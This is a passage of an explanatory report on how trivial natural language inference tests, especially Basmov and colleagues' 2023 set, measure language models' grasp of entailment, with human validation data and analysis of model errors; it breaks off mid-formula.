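# Testing whether language models understand language with inferences that people find trivial

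## What is a trivial inference test?

In a trivial inference test, the test taker reads two short sentences and judges whether the first shows that the second is true or false. The items require no special knowledge. For example, an English speaker who accepts "Her brother was singing" will also accept "Someone was singing", usually without noticing the inference. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) used pairs like this one to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It found that most models of that time did far worse than people.

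Trivial inference tests are deliberately easy. By 2023 users and researchers had collected long lists of chatbot failures, such as contradictory answers and unnoticed false assumptions in questions. People fail in these ways too. Someone may overlook a false assumption in a question about an unfamiliar field, or get a mathematics problem wrong, and nobody concludes that they do not understand English. It is much harder to picture a competent speaker who accepts "Fred's tie is very long" and then doubts that Fred's tie is long. Basmov and colleagues therefore hold that errors on items which require only a command of English are much stronger evidence that a model lacks human-like understanding. Getting every such item right is weaker evidence that a model has this understanding, since there may be many ways of getting easy pairs right.

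The premise is the sentence that the reader takes as given, and the hypothesis is the sentence that the reader has to judge from it. The reader chooses among three answers. Entailment means that, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that it may be either. If the premise is "Her brother was singing", then "Someone was singing" is an entailment, "Nobody was singing" is a contradiction, and "Her brother was singing in the kitchen" is neutral. If the premise is instead "Someone was singing" and the hypothesis is "Her brother was singing", the answer is neutral, because the singer may have been somebody else. Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some data sets have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so contradiction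 and neutral fall under the same label.

### Strict and loose entailment

The definition of entailment contains the word "must", which researchers have read more or less strictly. On the strict reading, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) spells out, a set of premises entails a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which all the premises are true. A possible world is a complete way things could be, so even one far-fetched case with true premises and a false hypothesis defeats the entailment. Strict entailment keeps the ordinary meanings of words, whereas entailment in formal logic has to hold under every reinterpretation of the non-logical words. For example, "Tom is thin" strictly entails "Tom is not overweight" but does not formally entail it, because a logician may reinterpret "thin" to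 mean, for example, "tall".

The textual entailment challenges, a series of competitions for computer programs, used a looser definition. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) records the first, which Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised for PASCAL, a European research network. In that challenge, a text entails a hypothesis if people reading the text would typically infer the hypothesis, and annotators were told to answer True even if the inference was only very probable. One text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could in theory have been severely wounded and died in 1994, but they kept the label True. On the strict reading, the answer is neutral if that is possible at all.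 *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) required only that a reader could infer that the hypothesis was "most likely true". The guidelines for a later round, *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), from the US standards institute NIST, still give this as the standard definition.

The organisers allowed this looseness because they wanted a common test for programs that answer questions, summarise news or extract facts, and a question-answering program that would not give a year for the cardinal's death would be of little use. But the looseness also makes the boundary of entailment unclear. In the third challenge, three annotators judged each pair, and Giampiccolo and colleagues removed 19.2% of the pairs from the test set because the annotators disagreed, in some cases because the hypothesis stated as fact what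 the text gave only as a personal opinion. Stanford NLP's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* further divides the True pairs of challenge data into strictly entailed ones and merely implied ones. Hypotheses that repeat part of a quotation often fall in the second group, since the quoted speaker may be wrong.

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same situation. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of some 570,000 pairs by showing people the caption of a picture and asking them for another caption that was true, possibly true or false of the same picture. Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues, in *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, discuss a pair from this collection in which one caption describes children enjoying themselves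 on a beach and the other describes adults swimming there. The captions contradict each other if they describe the same group in the same picture, but both can be true if they are read as separate statements.

Trivial inference tests need the strict notion of entailment, especially for their neutral items. Suppose the premise is "Mike reportedly worked all night" and the hypothesis is "Mike worked all night". A report is usually some evidence, so a reader who takes entailment to mean "most likely true" could defend that answer. Only the strict reading makes neutral the single right answer, although the people Basmov and colleagues asked did choose neutral for items of this kind. A model that answers entailment may have failed to account for the adverb's meaning, or it may have accounted for it but applied a laxer standard of proof. The test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures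 the ability it is meant to measure, depends partly on which of these happened.

An error can be hard to interpret even when the test is whether a statement entails itself. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) ran this test on models and reports very few errors. One recorded explanation for an error was that the two statements convey the same information, so there is no logical inference between them. The paper classes this as a reasoning mistake, but it could equally be a mistake about the word "inference", which in everyday talk means arriving at something new.

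### Putting "someone" in place of a phrase

The opening pair belongs to a family of inferences that Wilson and Sperber described in *Ordered Entailments* (1979). They used entailment in the strict sense, meaning that if the first sentence is true, the second must also be true. They observed that many of a sentence's entailments come directly from its grammar. Replacing any grammatical unit of the sentence with an indefinite expression such as "someone", "something" or "do something" normally produces a sentence that follows from the original. Their example was "You've eaten all my apples".

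| Unit replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| my | You've eaten all someone's apples. |
| my apples | You've eaten all of something. |
| all my apples | You've eaten something. |
| eaten all my apples | You've done something. |
| you | Someone's eaten all my apples. |
| the whole sentence | Something's happened. |

Wilson and Sperber, who credited Noam Chomsky with first noticing the link, called these the grammatically specified entailments of the sentence. Some of them form chains. If you have eaten all of something, you have eaten something, and so you have done something. The list leaves out entailments that depend on the meanings of particular words, such as "You've eaten some fruit," which follows from the apple sentence only for a reader who knows that apples are fruit.

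Wilson and Sperber wanted to explain emphasis. "It is Peter who is married to Sarah" and "It is Sarah that Peter is married to" have the same entailments, but a speaker of the first takes for granted that someone is married to Sarah, and a speaker of the second that Peter is married to someone. Wilson and Sperber thought that grammar and stress put a sentence's entailments in an order of importance. Basmov and colleagues used the substitutions but not the ordering, and they replaced only noun phrases, such as "her brother" and "all my apples". In this report, "indefinite-pronoun substitution" means this narrower operation.

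This inference is an instance of a logical rule called existential generalisation. Let *b* stand for her brother and S(*x*) for "*x* was singing". The premise is S(*b*), and the hypothesis is ∃*x* S(*x*), or "there is at least one *x* such that *x* was singing". If S(*b*) is true, her brother is such an *x*, so the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Strictly, "someone" also requires the singer to be a person, which "brother" implies.

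Negation can break the inference. "Her brother was not singing", ¬S(*b*), does not entail "No one was singing", ¬∃*x* S(*x*), because a sister may have been singing. It does entail "Someone was not singing", ∃*x* ¬S(*x*), because the indefinite "someone" is then outside the negation. Replacing a phrase that is itself negative can also fail. Wilson and Sperber pointed out that a mechanical substitution would turn "He saw no one" into "He saw someone", which contradicts it. They left the exact rule for such cases open.

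"I hope that" blocks the inference in another way. "I hope that her brother was singing" reports a hope, which the speaker can have whether or not anybody sang. The premise therefore does not establish S(*b*), and without S(*b*) we cannot generalise to "Someone was singing", so that hypothesis is neutral. The inference fails because the hypothesis drops "I hope that", not because it replaces "her brother" with "someone".

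### Other inferences of the same kind

Going from "her brother" to "someone" is a step from specific to general, and other words allow such steps too. An inference made by swapping a word for a more general or more specific one is called a monotonicity inference. In the upward direction, "Jack is a dog" entails "Jack is an animal", because all dogs are animals. Negation reverses the direction, so "Jack isn't an animal" entails "Jack isn't a dog", but not the other way round, since Jack could be a cat. Downward inferences are also possible without "not". For example, "All animals need water" entails "All dogs need water", since whatever is true of every animal is true of every dog.

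Uncertainty adverbs cancel an otherwise obvious entailment. "Mike worked all night" entails itself, but "Mike allegedly worked all night" neither entails nor contradicts it, because the allegation may be true or false.

The remaining two kinds concern a clause inside a larger sentence. A presupposition trigger is a word or construction whose use assumes that the embedded clause is true, such as "realize that". A non-factive, such as "suspect that" or "think that", leaves open whether the clause is true. In an example from Basmov and colleagues, "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" entails "Something hit a light post". If the same clause follows "I suspect" instead, the correct answer is neutral.

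Unlike an ordinary entailment, a presupposition tends to survive negation. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues give the premise "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract in 1992". It follows that ITEL won, and they observe that this presupposition remains when Smith did not know it. Linguists disagree about what presuppositions are. Wilson and Sperber wanted to abandon presupposition as a separate category and counted "Susan left" as an entailment of "Susan regrets that she left". The dispute does not change the answer when the premise is a plain affirmative sentence.

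### The FraCaS test suite

Testing a program's grasp of meaning with inferences predates today's language models. FraCaS, short for "A Framework for Computational Semantics", was a European project of the 1990s. Its report *Using the Framework*, by Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), contains a test suite in which each problem gives one or more premises and then asks a question. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not imply that no delegate finished it, since some may have finished late, so the suite's answer is "Don't know". MacCartney later put the suite into machine-readable form in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* and turned the questions into hypotheses. He counted 346 problems, of which 192 have a single premise. The answer is "Yes" for 180 problems, "Don't know" for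 94 and "No" for 31; the other 41 have a more complicated answer or none of these.

In the report, Cooper and colleagues justified the format by claiming that inferential ability is not only a central manifestation of semantic competence but "centrally constitutive of it". On this view, knowing what a sentence means consists largely in drawing the right inferences, so inference tasks are the best way to test a program's semantic capacity. They argued that a theory that assigns a meaning to a sentence has to predict when the sentence is true, and that the only way to check this prediction against speakers' judgements is to work out which sentences follow from which. A later section discusses whether the claim holds for language models.

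The same report warns that a fair suite must include inferences that do not follow. Otherwise it would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating", and a program that always answered "Yes" would get full marks. The report also warns that the ability to solve very elementary items, set out neatly with their premises, should perhaps not count for much. Confirming or rejecting the same inferences from a substantial stretch of text is much harder. This is consistent with the argument of Basmov and colleagues, who drew their conclusion from errors on easy items and did not need correct answers to count for much.

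Specialists wrote the FraCaS answers from their own intuitions. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues tried 15 of the problems on 46 people, mostly employees of the University of Gothenburg whose first language was Swedish. Participants agreed strongly with the official answer when it was "Yes" or "No". Agreement varied most on the "Don't know" items, where some participants said "Yes", possibly because they used background knowledge that the premises did not contain. The sample was narrow, and the researchers had picked some of the problems because they looked doubtful. Still, the result fits the difficulty with "most likely true", which is that people readily fill in what a text leaves open, even when told to use only the given sentences.

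## How is such a test set built and checked against people?

Half of the basic pairs in Basmov and colleagues' test set began as ordinary sentences on web pages. Without using a language model, Basmov searched for random keywords, picked suitable sentences from the resulting pages, and simplified some by hand, for instance by removing a surrounding clause.

One hundred of these pairs test indefinite-pronoun substitution. Their gold label, the answer the test's makers count as correct, is always entailment. Another hundred test uncertainty adverbs. The premise contains the adverb and the hypothesis leaves it out, so the gold label is always neutral. Each adverb pair comes in nine versions, with "allegedly", "hopefully", "possibly", "presumably", "probably", "purportedly", "reportedly", "seemingly" and "supposedly", which makes 900 items.

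The other 200 basic pairs are monotonicity inferences from the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues built to test earlier programs (*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, 2019). In 100 of them, the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, if someone planted blue and purple pansies in a flower bed, they planted pansies there. In the other 100, the hypothesis does not follow, and the gold label is neutral. For example, if Susan made a dress for Jill, the dress may or may not have been long.

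Basmov and colleagues then put each premise inside a larger sentence and left the hypothesis unchanged. They used 23 presupposition triggers. Most are expressions such as "know", "realize" and "be glad", and the rest are constructions such as "This explains why he came" and "After he came, I cooked dinner". They also used 23 non-factives, such as "feel", "hope" and "believe". For the adverbs, they embedded a random 100 of the 900 items under the triggers. They skipped the non-factives for these items because a premise like "I guess he allegedly worked all night" expresses the same doubt twice.

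For example, one pronoun pair has the plain premise "Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth to a healthy baby boy" and the hypothesis "Someone has given birth to a healthy baby boy".

| Words added before the premise | Type | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| none | plain | entailment |
| We are happy that | presupposition trigger | entailment |
| I hope | non-factive | neutral |

Using all the triggers and non-factives gives 47 versions of this pair. The answer is entailment in 24 of them and neutral in the other 23. The hypothesis is the same in every version, so a model cannot find the answer from the hypothesis alone.

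Counted this way, the full set has 17,300 pairs, all derived from 400 basic ones. A model that mishandles one odd premise can get dozens of items wrong, so the set provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

The prompt showed a model the two texts and asked whether, given the first, the second was true, false or neutral. Basmov and colleagues give three reasons for including no solved examples. Items within a group are so alike that a model could copy the pattern from a few examples. In real use, models have to make these inferences as part of other tasks. Most importantly, Basmov and colleagues wanted to know whether models learn such inferences from text by themselves, not whether clever prompting can produce them. The models in the study were poorly suited to testing this, since they had all received further training to follow instructions. Basmov and colleagues acknowledge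 that they cannot tell which stage of training the errors came from.

### Groups with a single answer

The plain and embedded versions together form eleven groups, and all items in a group have the same gold label. Basmov and colleagues grouped the items this way because an average over mixed items can hide how a model behaves. In a combined average, a model that fails on every pronoun item and succeeds on every adverb item would look mediocre at both.

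The drawback is that a model can score perfectly on a group without making any inference. A model that always answers "true" gets 100% on the plain pronoun group. One version of GPT-4 from 2023 came close to doing this. It answered "true" to every plain pronoun item and to 97% of the pronoun items under non-factives, where the correct answer is "neutral". Its perfect score on the plain group is therefore weak evidence that it made the inference.

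Averaging over the groups does not solve the problem. Seven of the eleven have the gold label neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would average 64%, higher than five of the six models in the study. The set guards against such programs only if we compare a model's scores on different groups. The plain Crown Princess item and its "I hope" version are a minimal pair, two items that differ in one small way that changes the correct answer. If earning a point required getting both items in such a pair right, that version of GPT-4 would have scored about 3% at most.

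### Checking the answers with people

To find out whether the items are trivial for people, Basmov and colleagues drew 100 from each of the eleven groups and had three people label each item. The annotators came from a pool of five native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers chose these five because their earlier work for the team had been reliable. Labeling an item normally took about 22 seconds.

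A majority of the three annotators chose the gold label on 97.55% of the 1,100 items, and all three chose it on 91%. The table gives the majority's percentage for each group.

| Basic pairs | Plain | Under presupposition triggers | Under non-factives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun substitution | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Monotonicity, hypothesis follows from plain premise | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Monotonicity, hypothesis does not follow | 94 | 95 | 100 |
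| Uncertainty adverbs | 100 | 99 | not used |

For the items that do not come from MED, Basmov and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.94. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases in which two annotators of the same item agree, and P_e is the share we would expect if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. In these groups about 40% of the labels are entailment and 60% neutral, so P_e is about 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. All three annotators gave the gold label on 95.8% of the items, so P_o is about 0.97, and (0.97 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) is about 0.94.

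The majority rejected the gold label on 27 items, 26 of them from MED. Annotators tended to reject the same labels, which suggests that some of the labels are doubtful. The figures imply that a single annotator gave the gold label about 96% of the time. If the remaining answers were careless mistakes made independently, a majority of three would have given the gold label on more than 99% of the items, but it did so less often. For example, one item goes from "I don't eat chicken skin" to "I don't eat chicken skin at any cost", with the gold label entailment. By the monotonicity rule, someone who never eats it also never eats it at any cost. But many readers will take the second sentence as a more emphatic refusal, and Basmov and colleagues remark that one model's answer of "neutral" seemed reasonable here.

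The check supports the claim that careful English speakers give the expected answers to these questions, especially the pronoun and adverb items. But the researchers used only five people and chose them for their reliability, so the results don't show how well speakers in general would do, or how often a hurried or bored person would make mistakes. The comparison with models also favours the people in two ways. Their answers were combined by majority vote, which can cancel out one person's mistakes, while each model's score comes from a single run. Basmov and colleagues also gave the people examples of the three labels, using inferences that the set does not test, but gave the models none. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from task demands, which are whatever a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding the instructions.

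### The origin of the monotonicity items

MED gets its labels from a rule, which may be why people rejected some of them. Yanaka and colleagues took sentences from a grammatically analysed collection and ran a program that marks each phrase as upward or downward. In "All workers joined for a French dinner", "French dinner" is in an upward position because the sentence implies that all workers joined for a dinner. "Workers" is in a downward position because the sentence also implies that all new workers joined for a French dinner.

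Next, 128 online workers replaced a marked phrase with a more specific one, in three different ways. They rewrote only the phrase because earlier collections, in which people wrote whole hypotheses freely, had turned out to contain hidden biases. This produced 15,339 hypotheses. Under the rule, a hypothesis was labeled an entailment if the replaced phrase was in a downward position and a non-entailment if it was in an upward one.

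Three other workers then judged each pair as entailment, non-entailment or unnatural. All three matched the computed label on only 3,354 pairs, or 22%, and none did on 3,650 pairs. Clumsy rewriting explains part of the mismatch. For example, one worker had turned "Tom doesn't live in Boston" into "Tom doesn't live in yes", which a judge could reasonably call unnatural. But Yanaka and colleagues also concluded that some of the labels are hard even for people to determine.

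They kept the 3,354 pairs as candidates. They made more pairs by swapping premise and hypothesis and reversing the label, but only when the reversed label would be correct. It would be wrong for synonyms, for example, since "Tom is no longer a child" and "Tom is no longer a kid" entail each other. They ended up with 4,068 pairs from the online workers and added 1,314 from linguistics publications and older test suites, including 37 from FraCaS.

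Agreement on the first kind of item is thus high partly because Yanaka and colleagues threw out the pairs on which people disagreed. Some items of the second kind are far from trivial. One premise is "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors", and the hypothesis has "male singers" in place of "tenors". The hypothesis follows because each soprano sang with at least three tenors, and so with at least three male singers, but most readers will need a moment to see this. Basmov and colleagues drew their 200 pairs from a pool that contains such items.

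The two sets also use different labels. MED has only entailment and non-entailment, and it counts contradictions as non-entailment. Basmov and colleagues labeled all their non-entailments neutral, but for one of the 100 plain ones, most of their annotators chose contradiction.

### Labels that depend on the definition

Some gold labels are correct only under one definition of entailment. Under the strict definition, all nine adverbs block the inference. The first textual entailment challenge required only that the conclusion be "most likely true". Under that definition, "Mike probably worked all night" arguably entails "Mike worked all night". The same is true of "presumably" and perhaps "reportedly", but not "possibly".

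The two test sets also conflict over non-factives. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) lists a text in which the government claims that two out of three Americans are fat. The annotators marked the hypothesis that two out of three Americans are fat as True, although the organisers concede that it is not certain. Basmov and colleagues count "claim" as a non-factive, so the same inference would be neutral in their set.

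Basmov and colleagues' annotators agreed with the strict labels on all 100 plain adverb items. But if the nine adverbs were equally common in that sample, only about eleven of the items contained "probably". A few more judgements on "probably", from people other than the five chosen annotators, would be more informative than another hundred on "allegedly".

Recent papers tend to state how they define entailment. The Hebrew annotation guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) use a strict definition, under which a plausible detail that the premise does not mention is neutral, not entailed. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) instead distinguishes explicit entailments, which are there in the text, from implied ones, which take an extra step that relies on shared context. In a check by six experts, with three judging each item, the majority matched the given label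 93.5% of the time. This suggests that readers can agree on both kinds of inference when they know which kind to look for.

Dagan and colleagues' two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.6, and the team discarded the rest. One organiser then removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial. When participants later judged parts of the remaining data, they agreed with the labels on 91% to 96% of the pairs. As with MED, much of the agreement on the finished set comes from how the pairs were selected.

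### How much people disagree

People disagree far more on ordinary NLI items than on trivial ones. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, took 225 caption pairs originally labelled neutral and had five people judge each again. All five agreed on 105. Three of the five, picked at random, would agree about 61% of the time, against at least 91% on the trivial items, which had three annotators each. The comparison is rough, since Riedler and colleagues chose neutral items because they expected them to be sensitive to a change of evidence. The annotators were also fairly confident where they disagreed, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 6 on items that split three to two.

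People can disagree even about a monotonicity inference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example whose premise is that technological advances "generally come in waves" and whose hypothesis is that advances in electronics do so. Of 100 people, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and one contradiction. The paper attributes the disagreement to different views of how electronics relates to technological advances. The word "generally" may also have contributed, since it allows exceptions and electronics could be one.

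Logical words such as "not", "every" and "most" do not seem to be the main cause of disagreement between annotators. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, analysed 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 human labels per item. Negation, quantifiers and monotonicity together accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in how much people disagreed. ChaosNLI contains only items on which just three of the first five annotators had agreed, so the result may not hold for clearer sentences.

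These disputes affect how we should read a model's errors. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined by hand 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model of that year, had got wrong. MNLI is a widely used collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of speech and writing. All 40 items left some room for interpretation. In one, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker thought they would like Liddy's the best. The gold label is neutral, but the model and 66 of 100 people answered entailment.

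Madaan and colleagues give no matching count for the items that the model got right, and they note that some of those were ambiguous too. But they found that the model's accuracy fell as human disagreement rose. When they replaced the original labels of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI with the majority choice of 100 people, 32% of the labels changed, and the model's accuracy rose from 64% to 70%. An error on MNLI may thus show only that a model chose the same label as a minority of readers. Disagreement among readers is much less likely to explain an error on "Someone has given birth to a healthy baby boy".

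Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied inferences that are merely probable, such as inferring from an accident on the highway that traffic is worse than usual. For each of 210 items, 25 to 30 people rated how likely the hypothesis was on a scale from 0 to 100. They agreed fairly well when they found it very likely or very unlikely. Their answers varied more in between, and they did not closely agree that any item was moderately likely. When new groups rated 30 of the items, the average ratings hardly changed, which suggests that the spread was not just noise. Eight language models gave far less varied answers than people did and seldom chose the middle of the scale.

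These ratings suggest a practical reason to use the strict definition in tests of trivial inferences. If "most likely true" counts as entailment, the test's makers have to draw a line below certainty, where people's estimates differ. Under the strict definition, two readers who find a hypothesis 60% and 90% likely should both answer "neutral".

### Language models as validators

Human checks are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to have a language model check the labels instead. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tried this on grammar tests made of minimal pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. They used 348 pairs from the English benchmark BLiMP, with about 20 human judgements per pair, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, with 12 judgements per pair. On 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French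 ones, at least half of the judges preferred the sentence labelled unacceptable, so a good validator should flag those labels as doubtful.

Three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) chose the better sentence of each pair. In a separate test, they rated every sentence on its own from 1 to 5. Tang and Qu compared the models with panels of one, three and five human judges, and scored both against the remaining judges.

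On the English pairs, the models' choices agreed with the remaining judges 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than the five-judge panel did. But about 94.5% of the labels are sound, so a validator that approved every pair would agree with the judges about as often. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while a single human judge caught 47%. When the models rated sentences separately, they caught 38% to 52% but also flagged many sound pairs. With only 19 doubtful English pairs, these percentages are rough, and the planned comparison between the best model and three human judges was inconclusive.

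Tang and Qu then examined what happens if a benchmark's makers delete the pairs that a model flags. Their main filter, which used Gemini's ratings, had flagged some pairs whose labels people supported. Ten smaller open models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on these pairs than on the supported pairs that the filter had not flagged. Deleting every flagged pair from the full sets raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points. Deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

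Some pairs are hard for people as well as for models. The models also scored 13.7 points lower on sound pairs that a single human judge had flagged, and 21.7 points lower on those that a majority of three judges had flagged. The gap for pairs flagged by the main filter was larger than for one judge but no larger than for three. It grew to between 27 and 33 points when the validating models had to choose between the two sentences. On the French pairs, all ten models scored higher after filtering by a model than after filtering by people, by 3.4 points on average. On the English pairs, and in a later repetition with Dutch, average scores were practically the same with either filter.

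The likely reason is that the validating models and the tested models learned from similar text. If a correct sentence uses wording that is rare in that text, the validator flags the pair and the tested model gets it wrong, although native speakers see no problem. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred the sentence with "matériaux" to the one with "médiums", but all the validators flagged the pair and only two of the ten models got it right. Tang and Qu point out that their data don't show why the errors coincide.

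Nobody has run the same experiment on Basmov and colleagues' inference set, whose most informative items are those that people find obvious and models get wrong. A model used to check the labels would mark those items as mislabelled if it had the same weakness. Tang and Qu advise benchmark makers to send flagged items to several human judges instead of deleting them, and to publish each judge's answers so that others can repeat the check.

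## What did language models get wrong?

Basmov and colleagues tested six models, all now several generations old. Five came from OpenAI: text-davinci-003, two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4. The sixth was Meta's LLaMA 2 70B. The four digits in a name such as gpt-4-0314 give the version's month and day, in this case 14 March 2023. They posted their first results on 24 May 2023 and a revision on 11 April 2024. The scores for gpt-4-0613 and LLaMA 2 come from the revision, because both models came out after the first posting.

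The best of the six models averaged 71% over the eleven groups of items, compared with 97.55% for people and 64% for a program that always answers "neutral".

### Plain pairs

For each pair, the models had to answer "true", "false" or "neutral". The table shows the range of their scores, in per cent, on two of the plain groups, along with the scores a model would get by always giving the same answer.

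| | Pronoun substitution | Uncertainty adverbs |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | entailment | neutral |
| Lowest model | 9 | under 5 |
| Highest model | 100 | 70 |
| People (majority of three) | 100 | 100 |
| Always "true" | 100 | 0 |
| Always "neutral" | 0 | 100 |

The lowest accuracy on the pronoun pairs was 9%. On about nine pairs in ten, the model with that score failed to conclude that someone did what the premise says a particular person did. For example, given that Crown Princess Mary has given birth to a healthy baby boy, it would usually fail to conclude that someone has given birth to a healthy baby boy.

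Every plain pronoun item has the same answer, so the range from 9% to 100% may reflect how readily the models answered "true" as much as how well they made the inference.

On the adverb items, a model might have treated entailment as "most likely true". If it then answered "true" for "probably", "presumably" and "reportedly" and "neutral" for the other six adverbs, it would score 67%. This loose definition could account for most of the errors of the best model, which scored 70%, but not for a score below 5%. A model scores that low only if it misses the neutral answer almost every time, even when the premise contains "possibly" or "allegedly".

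### The same pairs in two contexts

The embedded items show more clearly what the models were doing. A reader who understands the start of the premise should answer "true" after "We are happy that" and "neutral" after "I hope".

The next table gives the percentage of pronoun items to which people and three of the models answered "true" in each context. The last column is the first percentage minus the second, and does not come from Basmov and colleagues.

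| | "True" under presupposition triggers (correct) | "True" under non-factives (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 72 | 57 | 15 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 100 | 97 | 3 |

All three models answered "true" to more than half of the items under non-factives, so they usually treated what a speaker merely hoped, guessed or believed as established. The two older models also made the opposite mistake. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 failed to answer "true" on 28% of the items under presupposition triggers, although the speaker took the relevant fact for granted.

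The difference matters because a habit of answering "true" raises both percentages together. Let *t* be the share of "true" answers under presupposition triggers and *f* the share under non-factives. If we give the two contexts equal weight, and if every answer other than "true" is "neutral", a model's accuracy is

½[*t* + (1 − *f*)] = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*)

A model that always gives one of the two answers has *t* = *f* and scores 50%. By this measure, gpt-4-0314 scores 67.5%, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 scores 57.5% and gpt-4-0613 scores 51.5%. These scores are upper limits, because some of the answers under non-factives may have been "false", which is also wrong.

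The later version of GPT-4 did worst on this comparison, although it had a perfect score on the plain pronoun items. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 improved from 90% to 100% on the items under presupposition triggers, but its rate of wrong "true" answers under non-factives rose from 55% to 97%. The simplest description of both changes is that the model had become much more likely to answer "true".

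Still, the subtraction may understate how sensitive gpt-4-0613 was to the difference between "We are happy that" and "I hope". A model that strongly prefers one answer has little room to show such sensitivity. If the 100% is exact, all of this model's rare answers other than "true" fell under non-factives, where "true" is wrong. In a sample of 100, that would be about three answers, which could be chance. Over all 2,300 pronoun items of that type, it would be about 69, with none under the triggers, and chance would be a poor explanation. The model may thus have been slightly sensitive to the difference, but this almost never changed its answer, so the result is much the same for someone relying on the answers.

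### Other wordings and step-by-step reasoning

Basmov and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt, in case a single unlucky one had caused these results, but performance remained moderate to low. The wording is therefore less likely to be the cause. However, the model still had to sort each pair into the same three categories. If it had trouble with the categories themselves, such as knowing when to use "neutral", rewording the question might not help.

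Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers, often helps with arithmetic and logic puzzles, where the model can work out intermediate results. In this test, the score on the pronoun items fell from 53% to 7% with chain-of-thought prompting, while the score under non-factives rose to 99%.

The model's 99% accuracy under non-factives such as "I hope" and "I guess" does not show that it had begun to notice what these words do to a sentence. A model that had noticed would still have answered "true" when the words were absent, but this one did so on only 7% of the pronoun items. It answered "true" at most 1% of the time under non-factives, so the two rates are at most seven points apart, compared with a hundred for people. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 53%, while a program that always answered "neutral" would get 50%. Step-by-step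 reasoning had moved the model towards "neutral", which was correct for the non-factives and wrong for the pronoun items.

Taken separately, the two scores lead to opposite conclusions about step-by-step reasoning. A researcher with only the non-factive items could have reported that it nearly solves the problem, while a researcher with only the pronoun items could have reported that it destroys an ability the model partly had.

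Earlier programs showed a similar trade-off on monotonicity inferences. When Yanaka and colleagues tested the best NLI programs of 2019 on MED, the programs that were more accurate on upward inferences tended to be less accurate on downward ones. A program that always accepts a more general word in place of a specific one will do well on plain sentences and badly on negated ones. Yanaka and colleagues then added training examples of both kinds and found that accuracy on each kind depended on its share of the training data. They took this as a sign that the programs might not be learning the general rule.

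Solved examples in the prompt might have raised the models' scores too. In *GLoRE*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) compiled twelve logical reasoning data sets and tested models on them with and without such examples. GPT-4 averaged 66% with no examples, 70% with one and 76% with five. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to statistical adaptation rather than better reasoning. Basmov and colleagues had left out solved examples partly to avoid this kind of gain.

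### How firm are the 2023 figures?

Each model's score comes from a single run at default settings, under which a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random. A second run could therefore give different answers to some items. This could change a score by a few points and reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but it is unlikely to turn 9% into 90%.

Basmov and colleagues also tested some of the models on samples of 100 items, not on whole groups. With *n* items in each context, the standard error of the difference between the two rates of "true" answers is roughly

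√[*t*(1 − *t*)/*n* + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*]

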